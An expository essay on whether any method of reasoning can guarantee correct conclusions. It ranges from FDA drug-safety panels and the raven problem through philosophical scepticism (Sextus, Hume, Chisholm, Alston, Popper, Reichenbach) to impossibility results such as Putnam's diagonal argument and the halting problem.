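# Can any method of reasoning guarantee correct conclusions? Experts, AI assistance and the answer "I don't know"

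## What would a guarantee of reaching the truth be?

Many philosophers have argued that no systematic way of reasoning guarantees reaching the truth. If they are right, someone can weigh the evidence carefully, consult experts, have an AI system look for mistakes, and still reach a false conclusion. On some questions, the best result of all that care may be "I don't know". How much the argument rules out depends on how strong a guarantee is meant, since some guarantees are provably impossible and others are fairly easy to secure.

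The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes panels of doctors and statisticians to advise on whether new medicines are safe. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that members discuss the question thoroughly and then vote simultaneously, since people who vote in turn may follow earlier votes. The result helps the agency gauge the committee's "collective view". A unanimous vote would show what the panel thinks, but it would not guarantee that the panel is right. A medicine's safety depends on what it does in people's bodies, and most of the people who will take a new medicine have not yet done so.

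Most careful drug approvals stand, but later evidence sometimes reveals safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, and the median wait for the first action was 2.2 years. Most of these actions added warnings to the label, which doesn't prove that the approval was a mistake, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Drugs approved this way are also not representative of drugs in general. *How safe are new drugs?* covers a broader group of 528 new substances that Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, of which 19 were later taken off the market because of safety problems.

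Reasoners agree when they give the same answer, correct or not. A method converges to the truth when, from some point on, it always gives the correct answer. If two methods both converge to the truth on a question, they eventually agree. But reasoners can agree without converging to the truth, as when every member of a panel says "safe" whatever the evidence.

### Methods and the situations they must cope with

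A method (or procedure) is a rule that takes the evidence and arguments so far and returns an answer or "I don't know". A method can be followed by one person, a panel, or a person working with an AI system. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, writes "I don't know" as a question mark to represent suspension of judgement. Suspending judgement here means considering a question and answering neither yes nor no, so someone who has never thought about a drug has not suspended judgement on it.

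A guarantee is a claim that a method succeeds in every situation consistent with its background assumptions, which are whatever the inquirer takes for granted in posing the question. A method can therefore reach the right answer in the actual situation without having a guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an entry on the mathematics of learning from observations, compares a fixed bias to a stopped watch, which may happen to show the right time but cannot be used to tell it. Lin traces this way of judging methods to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who defended induction, the step from observed cases to a general rule, on the ground that anyone who persists with it "must eventually correct any error". Lin reads "must" as covering every situation the inquirer has not ruled out, so the inquirer can work out whether the guarantee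 holds without knowing which situation is the real one.

### The raven problem

In the standard worked example, an ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black. She examines ravens one at a time and notes the colour of each. After every bird she may answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". She assumes that her observations are accurate and that, if a non-black raven exists, she would eventually find one by continuing to look.

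Suppose she uses ordinary induction. She says "yes" as long as every raven so far has been black, and switches permanently to "no" when a non-black one appears. If all ravens are black, she says "yes" after the first bird and never changes her answer, which is correct. If the first non-black raven is bird number 5,000, she wrongly says "yes" 4,999 times, then says "no" and is right from then on. The same is true wherever that bird appears in the sequence. In every situation her assumptions allow, she reaches the correct answer and keeps it, changing her mind at most once.

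She may still never learn that she has reached the truth. After 4,999 black ravens, her notebook looks exactly as it would if all ravens were black. Another thousand black ravens would not help, because in another allowed situation the non-black raven comes just after those. In *The Will to Believe*, an address published in 1896, the philosopher William James distinguished knowing something from knowing for certain that one knows it. He thought we may reach the truth although "no bell in us tolls" to announce it.

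In the raven problem, the question is whether all ravens are black, and only the answer "no" can be certain. One white raven proves it, assuming observations are accurate, while no finite number of black ravens can prove "yes". The same is true of the claim "This drug never causes liver failure", which one proven case refutes but no number of healthy patients establishes.

### Right by a known time, or right eventually

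The strongest guarantee one could ask for comes with a deadline: after so many observations, the answer will be correct, whichever situation is the real one. Lin calls this uniform convergence. A weaker guarantee, pointwise convergence, says only that the correct answer arrives sooner or later in each situation, after an amount of evidence that may differ from one situation to the next. Write $w$ for a situation that the background assumptions allow, $T(w)$ for the correct answer in it, and $M(w,m)$ for the answer that method $M$ gives there after $m$ observations. Then the two guarantees are

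$$\text{uniform:}\quad \exists n\ \forall w\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(w,m) = T(w)$$

$$\text{pointwise:}\quad \forall w\ \exists n\ \forall m \ge n:\ M(w,m) = T(w)$$

A method converges uniformly if there is an $n$ such that, in every situation, it is right from $n$ observations on. It converges pointwise if, in every situation, there is such an $n$, which may differ between situations. The change of order is easy to miss but makes a large difference, much as "there is a date that is everyone's birthday" differs from "everyone has a birthday".

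Ordinary induction achieves pointwise convergence in the raven problem. If the first non-black raven is bird number $k$, then $n = k$ works, and if all ravens are black, $n = 1$ works. But $k$ can be as large as you like, so no single $n$ works in every situation.

No method can guarantee a correct answer to "Are all ravens black?" after a fixed number of observations. Suppose some method is right in every situation from observation $n$ on. In one situation, all ravens are black. In another, the first $n$ ravens observed are black and the next is white. The evidence after $n$ birds is identical in both, so the method must give the same answer. "Yes" is wrong in the second situation, "no" is wrong in the first, and "I don't know" is not the correct answer in either. So no such $n$ exists for any method. This holds however clever the ornithologist is and however many colleagues and computers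 help her, as long as her answer depends on the evidence she has.

Whether a method can guarantee the truth also depends on the background assumptions, so a claim that some method does, or that none can, is incomplete unless it states them. If the ornithologist knows that exactly 1,000 ravens exist and that she will examine each of them once, she can be sure of having the correct answer by $n = 1{,}000$, so uniform convergence is possible. If she instead allows that a white raven might hide from observers for ever, even pointwise convergence is impossible, because an endless run of black ravens would fit both "yes" and "no", and no method can give both answers to the same evidence.

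An old objection to the eventual guarantee, which Lin credits to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is that the long run may be too long, and a rule about the long run does not determine what anyone should believe today. The objection has force, because a method that answers "no" through the first million black ravens, and only then turns to ordinary induction, also converges pointwise. Lin replies that we should require more wherever more is achievable, and in particular stability, which means that once a method reaches the true answer, it keeps giving that answer.

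Stability does exclude the perverse method. Suppose a method gives the answer "no" after some run of black ravens. If it is convergent, it must switch to "yes" after enough further black ravens, since all ravens may be black. But a white raven could appear just after the switch, in which case "no" was correct and the method abandoned it. So a method that is both convergent and stable never answers "no" on black ravens alone. It may still answer "I don't know" for the first hundred birds, or the first million, as long as it does not do so for ever. Stability therefore limits what the ornithologist may say now, but it doesn't determine how long she will take to reach the truth.

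### Probably nearly right

Peirce considered drawing balls at random from an urn, putting each one back, to estimate the unknown share that are white. No finite number of draws reveals the exact share. But for any margin of error above zero and any probability short of certainty, enough draws will give an observed share within that margin of the true one, with at least that probability. Statisticians call a method with this property consistent.

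For the urn, we can calculate in advance how many draws are enough. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray, 2,000 draws put the estimate within five percentage points of the true share with a probability of at least 95%, whatever that share is. We can therefore set a deadline for an estimate that is probably nearly right, which was impossible for one that had to be exactly right.

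Drug regulators rely on a guarantee of this kind. When a trial of $n$ patients turns up no case of some harm, the "rule of 3" puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at $3/n$. If the true risk is $p$ and patients are independent, the chance of seeing no case is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small, and this falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. A regulator who always infers "the risk is at most $3/n$" from such a trial will therefore draw a false conclusion in at most about 5% of trials, whatever the true risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool drug studies, presents the rule but warns that detecting no events does not show a drug to be harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harms.

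The resulting limit can be very loose. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes a development programme in which 6,000 patients are followed for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, and none has liver failure. The rule gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the programme has ruled out only rates more than a hundred times the normal one. The probability also depends on the assumption that the volunteers are representative of the people who later take the drug, and they may be healthier or sicker.

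Another drawback is that the estimate answers a different question from the original one. After 300 randomly chosen ravens, all black, the rule of 3 supports "at most 1% of ravens are not black". It does not support "all ravens are black", since one white bird among ten million would make that false even though the estimate would still be excellent. For the drug panel the change may be harmless, because "safe" usually means that harms are rare or mild enough for the benefits to outweigh them, which is partly a question about rates. But when the question is whether there are any exceptions at all, a nearly correct estimate of the rate doesn't answer it.

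### Never wrong, but sometimes silent

A method can also aim to avoid error altogether. Suppose the ornithologist gives an answer only when the evidence entails it, meaning that the answer is true in every situation compatible with her assumptions and observations. Asked whether all ravens are black, she says "I don't know" until she sees a non-black raven, and then she says "no". She never makes a mistake, but if all ravens are black, she never gives the correct answer, "yes", however many ravens she observes.

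She cannot fix this by being a little bolder, because a method that answers "yes" after any finite run of black ravens is wrong if the next one is white. So no method for the raven problem can both avoid error and eventually give an answer in every situation. Ordinary induction always reaches the correct answer eventually, but it may be wrong along the way, possibly for a very long time. The sceptical method is never wrong, and no other method that never errs can do better, because answering any earlier would mean giving an answer that the evidence does not yet entail.

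James saw the same choice in ordinary life. He wrote that "Believe truth! Shun error!" are two different laws, and someone who cares only about the second can obey it by believing nothing. He thought this absurd as a rule for every case, and compared it to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle for ever rather than risk a wound. But he thought it wise to suspend judgement when nothing forces a decision, as in most scientific questions. Deciding when to suspend judgement requires weighing a missed truth against a false belief, and the mathematics does not settle how to do that.

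For a question like the one about ravens, the sceptical argument is that no method can guarantee being right by a known time, or avoid all error and still answer in every situation. A method can still guarantee being right eventually if we assume that a white raven would not stay hidden for ever, although proofs rule out even this for some harder questions. For questions about rates, a method can guarantee an answer that is probably nearly right, assuming fair sampling. A method can also guarantee never being wrong if its user is prepared to hear "I don't know" indefinitely.

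## Can a method of reasoning prove its own reliability?

The ornithologist's guarantee in the raven problem holds only if she sees colours correctly and a white raven would not hide from her for ever. She might want to prove those assumptions instead of making them. But to show that she sees colours correctly, she would have to look at some coloured things and check her answers, and she would be checking them with her eyes. Sceptical philosophers have argued since antiquity that every attempt to prove a method reliable runs into trouble of this sort. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

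1. A conclusion deserves trust only if we have a good reason to think that the method behind it is reliable.
2. We get that reason by using the same method, by using another method, or by using no method at all.
3. If we use the same method, we argue in a circle.
4. If we use another method, we need a good reason to think that it is reliable too, so we either go on to new methods for ever or come back to one we have already used.
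5. If we use no method, we are merely assuming that our method is reliable, and someone else could assume that it isn't.
6. A circle, an endless chain or a bare assumption gives nobody a good reason.
7. So no conclusion deserves trust.

The argument's modest claim is that nobody can prove a method reliable without assuming something or arguing in a circle. Its drastic claim is that nothing deserves trust. This follows only if trust requires the kind of prior reason described in the first premise. Most philosophers who resist the argument accept the modest claim and try to avoid the drastic one.

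### From the Pyrrhonists to Hume

The fullest surviving account of the views of the Pyrrhonists, an ancient school of sceptics, is Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century AD. Sextus lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead to suspension of judgement. Two of them, disagreement and relativity, raise doubt because people dispute a claim or because a thing appears differently to different observers. The other three, infinite regress, circular reasoning and hypothesis (assuming something without proof), block every attempt to settle the doubt. Suppose people disagree about something they perceive. If they appeal to another perception, that one needs confirming too, and so does the next. If they appeal to thought, people dispute thoughts as well, and confirming a thought by perception takes them back to where they began.

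Sextus has several arguments against assuming a starting point without proof. One is that an opponent who assumes the opposite has an equal claim to be believed. Another is that if we may assume things without proof, we might as well assume the conclusion. The first argument is weaker than it looks. If one person assumes that her eyes work and another assumes that his don't, neither has proved anything, but that doesn't make their assumptions equally likely to be true.

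Sextus concluded that we should suspend judgement, not that every method is unreliable, which would have been another disputed claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), modern sceptics question whether knowledge is possible, while Pyrrhonists such as Sextus question whether it is rational to believe things.

David Hume applied similar reasoning to induction in section IV of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Bread has nourished us before, so we infer that the next loaf will too. This assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that logic alone cannot support this assumption, because we can imagine without contradiction that nature changes its course. Experience cannot support it either, since concluding that the future will resemble the past because it has so far is itself an induction. Lin (2022), in *Modes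 of Convergence to the Truth*, describes this as a dilemma that aims to undermine any justification of any kind of inductive inference. Hume still made such inferences, like everyone else, and attributed them to custom, or habit.

Induction's good record supports induction only if we already reason inductively, and a worse rule can support itself in the same way. For example, a gambler who always expects patterns to break bets on black after ten reds at roulette and expects rain after ten sunny days. He is usually wrong about the weather and no better than chance at roulette. By his own rule, though, a long run of failures is a reason to expect success next time, so self-support cannot be what makes induction better than his rule.

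In the twentieth century, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the general puzzle under the name "the problem of the criterion". Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, takes an image from Descartes, who compared our beliefs to a pile of apples that need sorting before the bad ones spoil the rest. Sorting apples is easy because we know how good and bad ones look and taste, but to sort beliefs we need a method, and some methods are bad. We would judge a method by whether it keeps the good beliefs and throws out the bad, but to check this we must already be able to tell them apart. Chisholm reduces the puzzle to two questions, what we know and how we decide whether we know it. The sceptic holds that we can't answer either question without first answering the other.

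People can't escape the circle by always checking one method with another, because they have only a few sources of belief, such as perception, memory, introspection and reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that anyone who keeps looking for another source will soon have to rely on one she has already used. Someone with an endless supply of methods might in principle avoid this, but human beings must either reason in a circle or assume that some method is reliable.

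### Checking a gauge against its own readings

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel devised an example that shows what is wrong with using a method to prove its own reliability. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and writes down that the gauge read "full" and the tank was full. She repeats this at different fuel levels until she has a long list of entries, in all of which the gauge reading matches the level she wrote down for the tank. She infers from this list that the gauge is reliable.

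In Vogel's story the gauge happens to be reliable, so her conclusion is true. But she has learned nothing from her list, because her test could not have exposed a faulty gauge. If the needle had stuck at "half", she would have written "reads half, tank is half" on every line, and the record would still have been perfect.

She could do better by draining the tank, pouring in twenty litres from a measuring jug and seeing where the needle goes. This test is worth doing because the gauge could fail it. It relies on the jug and her eyesight, which is fine for checking a fuel gauge. Such reliance becomes a serious problem when she wants to check her eyesight itself, or the senses in general.

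Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, goes through ways one might try to prove that the senses are reliable. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend can check by looking, but then she is using her senses. A camera could record the scene, but someone has to look at the photograph. Even an ecology advanced enough to calculate where goldfinches must be would rest on observations. The success of predictions based on the senses doesn't help, because we find out whether a prediction succeeded by looking. The agreement of independent observers doesn't help either, because we have to listen to what they tell us.

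Alston imagined someone who lists a large sample of perceptual beliefs, finds that 97% of them were true, and concludes that the senses are reliable. That conclusion is not one of the premises, so the argument is not as crudely circular as "$p$, therefore $p$". But the person can establish the premises only by trusting the senses. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He found it plausible that memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are in the same position, though he did not claim to have proved it for any of them.

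A record of the senses provides a little more evidence than Roxanne's list. What looks like a goldfinch from forty metres may turn out, close up, to be a yellow leaf, so the score could have been 60% instead of 97%. A high score therefore rules out some kinds of error, but not the kind the sceptic has in mind, which affects every look in the same way.

### Knowing without a proof

Alston argued that a person can use the track record of her senses to justify trusting them, even though this reasoning is circular. He needs to assume only that someone who seems to see a tree, and has no reason for suspicion, is entitled to believe the tree is there. If so, she can collect many such beliefs and infer from them that her senses are reliable, without first having to justify that conclusion. Alston therefore rejected the premise that a conclusion deserves trust only if we already have a reason to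 trust the method.

Reliabilists reject it too. They hold that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process, whether or not the believer can show that the process is reliable. On this view, people can learn things by induction if it is in fact reliable, despite Hume's worry.

Alston had a good argument for dropping the premise. Suppose that seeming to see the tree is not enough, and that one also needs a justified belief that sight is reliable. By the same reasoning, one would then need another justified belief that this combination is reliable, and so on without end. At some point we have to accept that meeting a condition is sufficient, even if we haven't shown that it is. Alston asks "why not at the outset?", when the only condition is seeming to see the tree.

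Alston conceded that a circular argument cannot persuade someone who really doubts her senses, since she will doubt the premises as well. He also conceded that no one can finish defending a belief, the premises used to defend it, the premises used to defend those, and so on. He compares this to tying things down with rope. We can secure any particular belief as firmly as we like, but we cannot also secure every rope we use. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could defend himself in the same way. If gazing is reliable, he can show that it is by checking its record with more gazing. Alston wrote that this gives "a stone instead of bread" to anyone who wants to know which sources to trust.

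Vogel invented Roxanne as an objection to reliabilism. Because every step she takes uses a reliable process, reliabilists seem to have to agree that she comes to know that her gauge works. Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, argued that the same problem affects any theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable, since any such theory seems to make knowledge of reliability too easy to get. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* also argues that Alston's tolerance of circular arguments has worse consequences than he thought. We could require that people first know a source to be reliable, but this brings back the problem of the criterion, and with it the threat that we know nothing at all. Allowing knowledge that comes too easily seems a smaller mistake than denying all knowledge, but it is still wrong to say that Roxanne knows her gauge works.

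Reliabilists also have to specify which process they mean. Alston points out that the belief that a tree is nearby comes from sight, from sight at close range, and from something looking like a tree, and these processes may differ in reliability. Someone who asks whether a drug panel's method is reliable likewise has to specify whether she means expert judgement in general, this panel's judgement, or this panel's judgement on cancer drugs.

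### Starting from clear cases

Chisholm answered the problem of the criterion by starting with things we obviously know. He used the name "methodists" for philosophers who instead start with a rule and use it to decide what we know, such as John Locke, whose rule was that knowledge must come from sense experience. Chisholm objected that such a rule is very broad and that Locke never explained how he arrived at it. He also thought that it led to absurd results. In his view, Hume applied the rule so strictly that he rejected real knowledge along with mistaken beliefs, and was left with hardly any knowledge beyond his own present sensations.

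Particularists instead start from clear cases and draw rules from them. The English philosopher G. E. Moore thought he knew he had a hand, and that any theory implying he could not know this must be wrong. Chisholm draws rules from many such cases. One, which he credits to St Augustine, is to trust your senses unless something about the particular occasion, such as having taken a drug, gives you a reason not to.

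Chisholm admits that this takes for granted what the sceptic denies. "We can deal with the problem only by begging the question", he writes, adding that the sceptic also does so by assuming that we can't answer either question until we have answered the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, Robert Amico objected that Chisholm gives no independent reason for preferring his own assumption. Chisholm's main argument for particularism is that we do know many things, which is what particularists already assume. He seems to have accepted this, since he later wrote that the problem has no solution and that particularism is only the best of the bad options.

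Some philosophers, such as Paul Moser, start from the clear cases but treat them as open to revision. Coherentists go further and adjust cases and rules to each other until they fit together, so a plausible rule can sometimes overturn a case that once looked obvious. They still have to begin with some beliefs, and people who begin with different ones may reach different conclusions.

That problem is more serious in some subjects than in others. A drug panel can test a proposed safety standard on thalidomide, which everyone now agrees was unsafe in pregnancy, and reject the standard if the drug would have met it. In ethics, people often disagree about the cases as well as the rules, so two careful particularists can follow the advice perfectly and reach opposite conclusions.

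### Getting rid of errors

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, accepted Hume's argument and tried to do without induction. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he built on the fact that a single white raven refutes "all ravens are black" by deduction alone. In his account, scientists propose bold theories, try hard to refute them, and provisionally keep those that survive, without ever establishing that they are true or even probable.

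Popper conceded that refutations are not certain either. Somebody has to accept the report of a white raven, and the observer may have mistaken a gull for a raven. He thought scientists decide to accept such reports and can reconsider them later. He compared science to a building on piles driven into a swamp, where the builders stop driving the piles when they seem firm enough to carry the structure, even if the piles have not reached rock.

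The American philosopher Wesley Salmon raised a practical objection to Popper. Suppose a patient can take a drug that has survived twenty trials or one that nobody has ever tried. Popper can point out that the first drug has passed severe tests. If that gives no reason to expect it to work well tomorrow, it is hard to see why the patient should prefer it. If it does give a reason, Popper is relying on induction. Removing errors also leads to the truth only when the truth is among the candidates. Investigators who rule out two of three possible causes of an outbreak will settle on the wrong one if the real cause is a fourth they haven't considered.

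Like Popper, Peirce gave up on proving conclusions at the time they are drawn, but he claimed more for induction than Popper did. Lin recounts Peirce's story of an ancient Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. Peirce thought the Greek was right to do so, because if he is mistaken and keeps watching, he will find out. A panel that votes "safe" whatever the evidence can't be defended this way, because more evidence would never correct its mistakes.

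This avoids Hume's circle, because the proof that induction corrects itself is mathematical and uses no induction. It does use deduction, which Alston thought equally impossible to defend without a circle. But Peirce proves less than Hume asked for. He shows that the Greek will eventually be right if he would live to see any failure of the tide, but not whether the tide will rise tomorrow.

### Nothing to lose by induction

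The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in *Experience and Prediction* (1938), argued that we should use induction because it will succeed if anything does. He took its aim to be finding long-run frequencies, such as the share of patients who recover on a treatment. Let $f_n$ be the share who recover among the first $n$. A long-run frequency $p$ exists if $f_n$ eventually stays as close to $p$ as you like:

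$$\forall \varepsilon > 0\ \exists N\ \forall n \ge N:\ |f_n - p| < \varepsilon$$

Reichenbach's inductive rule is to estimate $p$ by $f_n$. If $p$ exists, then by definition these estimates eventually come within any given margin of it and stay there. If $p$ does not exist, no method can find it. So the inductive rule succeeds whenever any method could. Reichenbach compared our situation to that of a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that if anything will, an operation will. Philosophers call this argument a vindication of induction, because it is a defense of using the rule, not a claim that its results are true.

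A clairvoyant might do better than an inductive reasoner on single predictions. But the inductive reasoner could keep a record of the clairvoyant's successes and start following her predictions once that record was good enough.

A more damaging problem is that countless other rules have the same virtue. Suppose someone always adds 100 imaginary patients to the data, 50 of whom recover. If 90 of the first 100 real patients recover, Reichenbach's rule gives 90% and this one gives $(90+50)/200$, or 70%. After a million patients the imaginary ones hardly matter, and both rules converge to the same frequency. The vindication therefore gives a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the treatment today no reason to prefer 90% to 70%. This is Carnap's objection that we can learn nothing about now from the long run, which Lin notes was originally raised against Reichenbach.

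Lin's answer to the raven problem was stability, the requirement that a method never abandon a truth it has reached. He finds the idea in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates remarks that true opinions run away unless we tether them. Having to reach the truth and then keep it rules out some answers now, such as "no" after seeing only black ravens. Lin compares this to the reasoning of a party guest who may drink or drive but not both, and so must not drink if she has to drive.

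This strict form of stability does not help with Reichenbach's frequencies. If a coin is fair and exactly 500 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the inductive estimate is exactly right, but the next toss makes it wrong by about 0.05 percentage points. For tests of statistical hypotheses, Lin cites a weaker demand from the philosopher Konstantin Genin, that the chance of finding the truth should never drop much as the sample grows. In *Unified Inductive Logic*, Lin (2024) turns this into a general policy of asking for a guarantee of the exact truth where possible, otherwise for a high chance of the exact truth, and otherwise for a high chance of coming close.

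Lin's answer to Carnap rests on assumptions even in the case of the ravens. A sceptic can ask why we should hold methods to the highest standard they can meet, and can doubt that we would ever observe a white raven if one existed.

### How much of the sceptical argument survives

None of these philosophers proved a method reliable without assuming anything, and the modest claim gives a strong reason to think that nobody could. A more intelligent reasoner would face the same problem, because she would still have to use her intelligence to check that intelligence.

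To conclude that nothing deserves trust, the sceptic also needs the premise that we should trust a method only if we already have a reason to. He cannot prove that premise without using some method of reasoning, so by his own standard the premise doesn't deserve trust either. Sextus could reply that he doesn't believe the premise and is only holding his opponents to their own standards. That is a fair reply to philosophers who accept the premise, but Alston and the reliabilists don't, and the argument gives them no reason to, so it fails to show that nobody knows anything.

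It also doesn't show that all methods are equally good. People who share an assumption can use it to compare methods, even if none of them can prove it. If a white raven would eventually turn up, ordinary induction is better than always answering "no". If Roxanne's eyes and measuring jug can be trusted, she can discover that her needle is stuck, which she would never have learned from her list. A sceptic may refuse to accept that her eyes and jug can be trusted, but that gives her no reason to go back to the list.

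## What do the mathematical results rule out, and what do they leave possible?

Even if we ignore the sceptic and grant a reasoner perfect eyesight, a perfect memory and faultless logic, she will still be unable to answer some questions reliably. Since the 1930s mathematicians and philosophers have proved this for several kinds of question, usually by showing how to construct, for any method she might propose, a case in which it fails. The proofs are short and worth following, because people often think they rule out more than they do.

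### A sequence that beats any given method

Zeros and ones appear one at a time, and before each one a method has to predict which will come next. In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no method a computer could follow can learn every pattern that a computer could produce. Take any method, ask for its first prediction, and write down the opposite. Show the method that bit, ask for its next prediction, write down the opposite again, and carry on for ever. If $m(x_1 \dots x_t)$ is the method's prediction after $t$ bits, the sequence is

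$$x_{t+1} = 1 - m(x_1 \dots x_t)$$

The method gets every bit of this sequence wrong. For example, the method might predict whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 when there is a tie.

| Bits so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |

The sequence begins 10101 and goes on alternating for ever. A child would soon spot the pattern, but this method never will.

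We could patch the method with a rule that if it has seen at least two bits and they have strictly alternated, it should expect them to keep alternating. The patched method learns 10101…, but it has a new opposite sequence, which begins 1001101010 and alternates from the fifth bit on. A second patch would let the method learn that sequence too, but the resulting method would have another opposite sequence.

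The sequence that defeats a prediction method need not be random like the tosses of a fair coin. A method is computable if a computer program can work out its prediction from any finite string of bits in a finite time. If a method is computable, a program can also produce the sequence that defeats it, by repeatedly running the method on the string so far and adding the opposite of the predicted bit. So every computable method fails on some computable sequence, even though anyone who knew the exact rule behind that sequence could predict it perfectly.

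Putnam was arguing against Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic of induction. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam saw Carnap's programme as an attempt to design a "universal learning machine". Such a machine would have to be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam's argument shows that no machine can meet both requirements. Giving probabilities instead of definite predictions doesn't help, because at each step we can choose a next bit to which the method gave a probability of at most 50%.

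In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that does learn every computable sequence. One version averages the forecasts of all computable forecasting rules, giving more weight to rules that have done well so far. The method avoids Putnam's argument only because it is not computable, since no program can list all the rules that always produce a forecast without including some that sometimes get stuck. A computer can approximate a later version better and better, but it can never determine how close it has come. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that anyone who uses this version must eventually stop improving the approximation and make a prediction. If a program determines when to stop, the procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it.

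### How much a method misses

No method learns every sequence, and *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows that there is no best method either, because any method can be improved. Given a method and a sequence it fails to learn, we can combine the method with a second one that predicts that sequence. The combination starts with the original method and switches between the two after every mistake. If either method would eventually stop making mistakes on a sequence, so will the combination, since otherwise it would make infinitely many mistakes while following that method. The combination therefore learns every sequence the original method does, and also the one the original failed to learn.

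Belot also compares the number of sequences a method can learn with the number it can't. If a method makes no more mistakes after the first $n$ bits, those $n$ bits fix the rest of the sequence, because each later bit is whatever the method predicts. So a method can learn at most one sequence for each finite string of bits. The finite strings are countable, meaning that we can put them in a numbered list (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that the infinite sequences are not countable. He showed that, given any list of infinite sequences, we can build a new one that differs from the first sequence in its first bit, from the second in its second bit, and so on down the diagonal, so the new sequence is not on the list. This is why people call Putnam's proof a diagonal argument. Every method, computable or not, therefore eventually predicts perfectly on only countably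 many sequences and fails on uncountably many.

This is less serious than it sounds, because only countably many sequences are computable. Nearly all the sequences in the uncountable majority therefore follow no rule that a program could carry out, and being unable to predict them is no great failing. If we consider only computable sequences and computable methods, a method's successes and failures are both countably infinite, but Belot shows that the failures are still far more common in a more technical sense.

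He also considers an easier standard, which lets a method go on making mistakes forever as long as they become vanishingly rare. By this standard, the method that always predicts 1 succeeds on uncountably many sequences, since the 10th, 100th and 1,000th bits, and so on, can be anything if the rest are ones. But failure is still typical, in a sense that Belot explains with a game. Two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a growing sequence. One wants the method to succeed on the result and the other wants it to fail. The player who wants failure can always win by adding, on each turn, as many wrongly predicted bits as the sequence already contains. After each of her turns, at least half of all the predictions so far have been wrong.

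These results don't make it likely that a sensible method will fail on the next sequence it is applied to. A forecaster would need an opponent who knows her method and always does the opposite of what it predicts to face the sequence that Putnam constructs. A poker player might have such an opponent, but someone predicting the tides probably doesn't.

### Programs that may never stop

Prediction is difficult partly because the future is hidden. Deduction also has limits, even when nothing is hidden and the premises settle the answer. For example, a computer program's text determines whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. Working out which it will do is known as the halting problem, and the proof that no program can do this in every case goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

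Suppose someone has written a checker, which is a program that reads the text of any other program and answers "stops", "runs for ever" or "I don't know". Suppose also that its definite answers are never wrong. Now write a program $D$ that does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own text, which is possible by a standard programming trick.
2. It runs the checker on that text.
3. If the checker answers "stops", $D$ goes into an endless loop. If the checker gives either of the other answers, $D$ stops.

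If the checker answers "stops", then $D$ runs for ever, and if it answers "runs for ever", then $D$ stops, so either answer is wrong. Since the checker's definite answers are never wrong, it must say "I don't know" or get stuck and give no answer at all. So any checker must sometimes be wrong about whether a program stops or fail to give a definite answer.

When the checker answers "I don't know", $D$ stops. Anyone can find this out by running $D$, but that checker can't determine it. We could add $D$ to a list of programs that the checker recognises, but that would create a new checker, with a new $D$ that it can't decide. We can keep improving checkers this way, but none will handle every program. A checker can still be useful. For example, it can correctly report that a program without loops or other repetition always stops.

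Here, as with the ornithologist, the choice is between risking error and sometimes staying silent, and a method that risks error can still be right eventually. One such method runs the program, answers "runs for ever" as long as it is running, and changes the answer to "stops" if it stops. If the program stops at step 5,000, the method is right from then on, and if it never stops, the method is right from the beginning. "Runs for ever" corresponds to "all ravens are black", and the program stopping corresponds to finding a white raven. Genin and Kelly (2017) note in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that we can verify that an unknown program will stop but not that it never will.

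Even this kind of guarantee is impossible for some questions, such as whether a program that takes a number as input will stop on every input. Let $M$ be any computable method that reads the program's text and gives an endless series of answers, each "yes", "no" or "I don't know", which may change any number of times. We can write a program $E$ that, on input $n$, runs $M$ on $E$'s own text, counts how many times $M$ answers "no", and stops when the count reaches $n$.

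- Suppose $M$ settles on "yes". Then it has answered "no" only finitely many times, say seven, so $E$ never stops on input 8, and "yes" is wrong.
- Suppose $M$ settles on "no". Then it answers "no" infinitely often, so $E$ stops on every input, and "no" is wrong.

So $M$ never settles on the right answer about $E$. Mathematicians can still prove that many programs, such as one that adds 1 to any number it receives, stop on every input. But no computable method is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right answer for every program.

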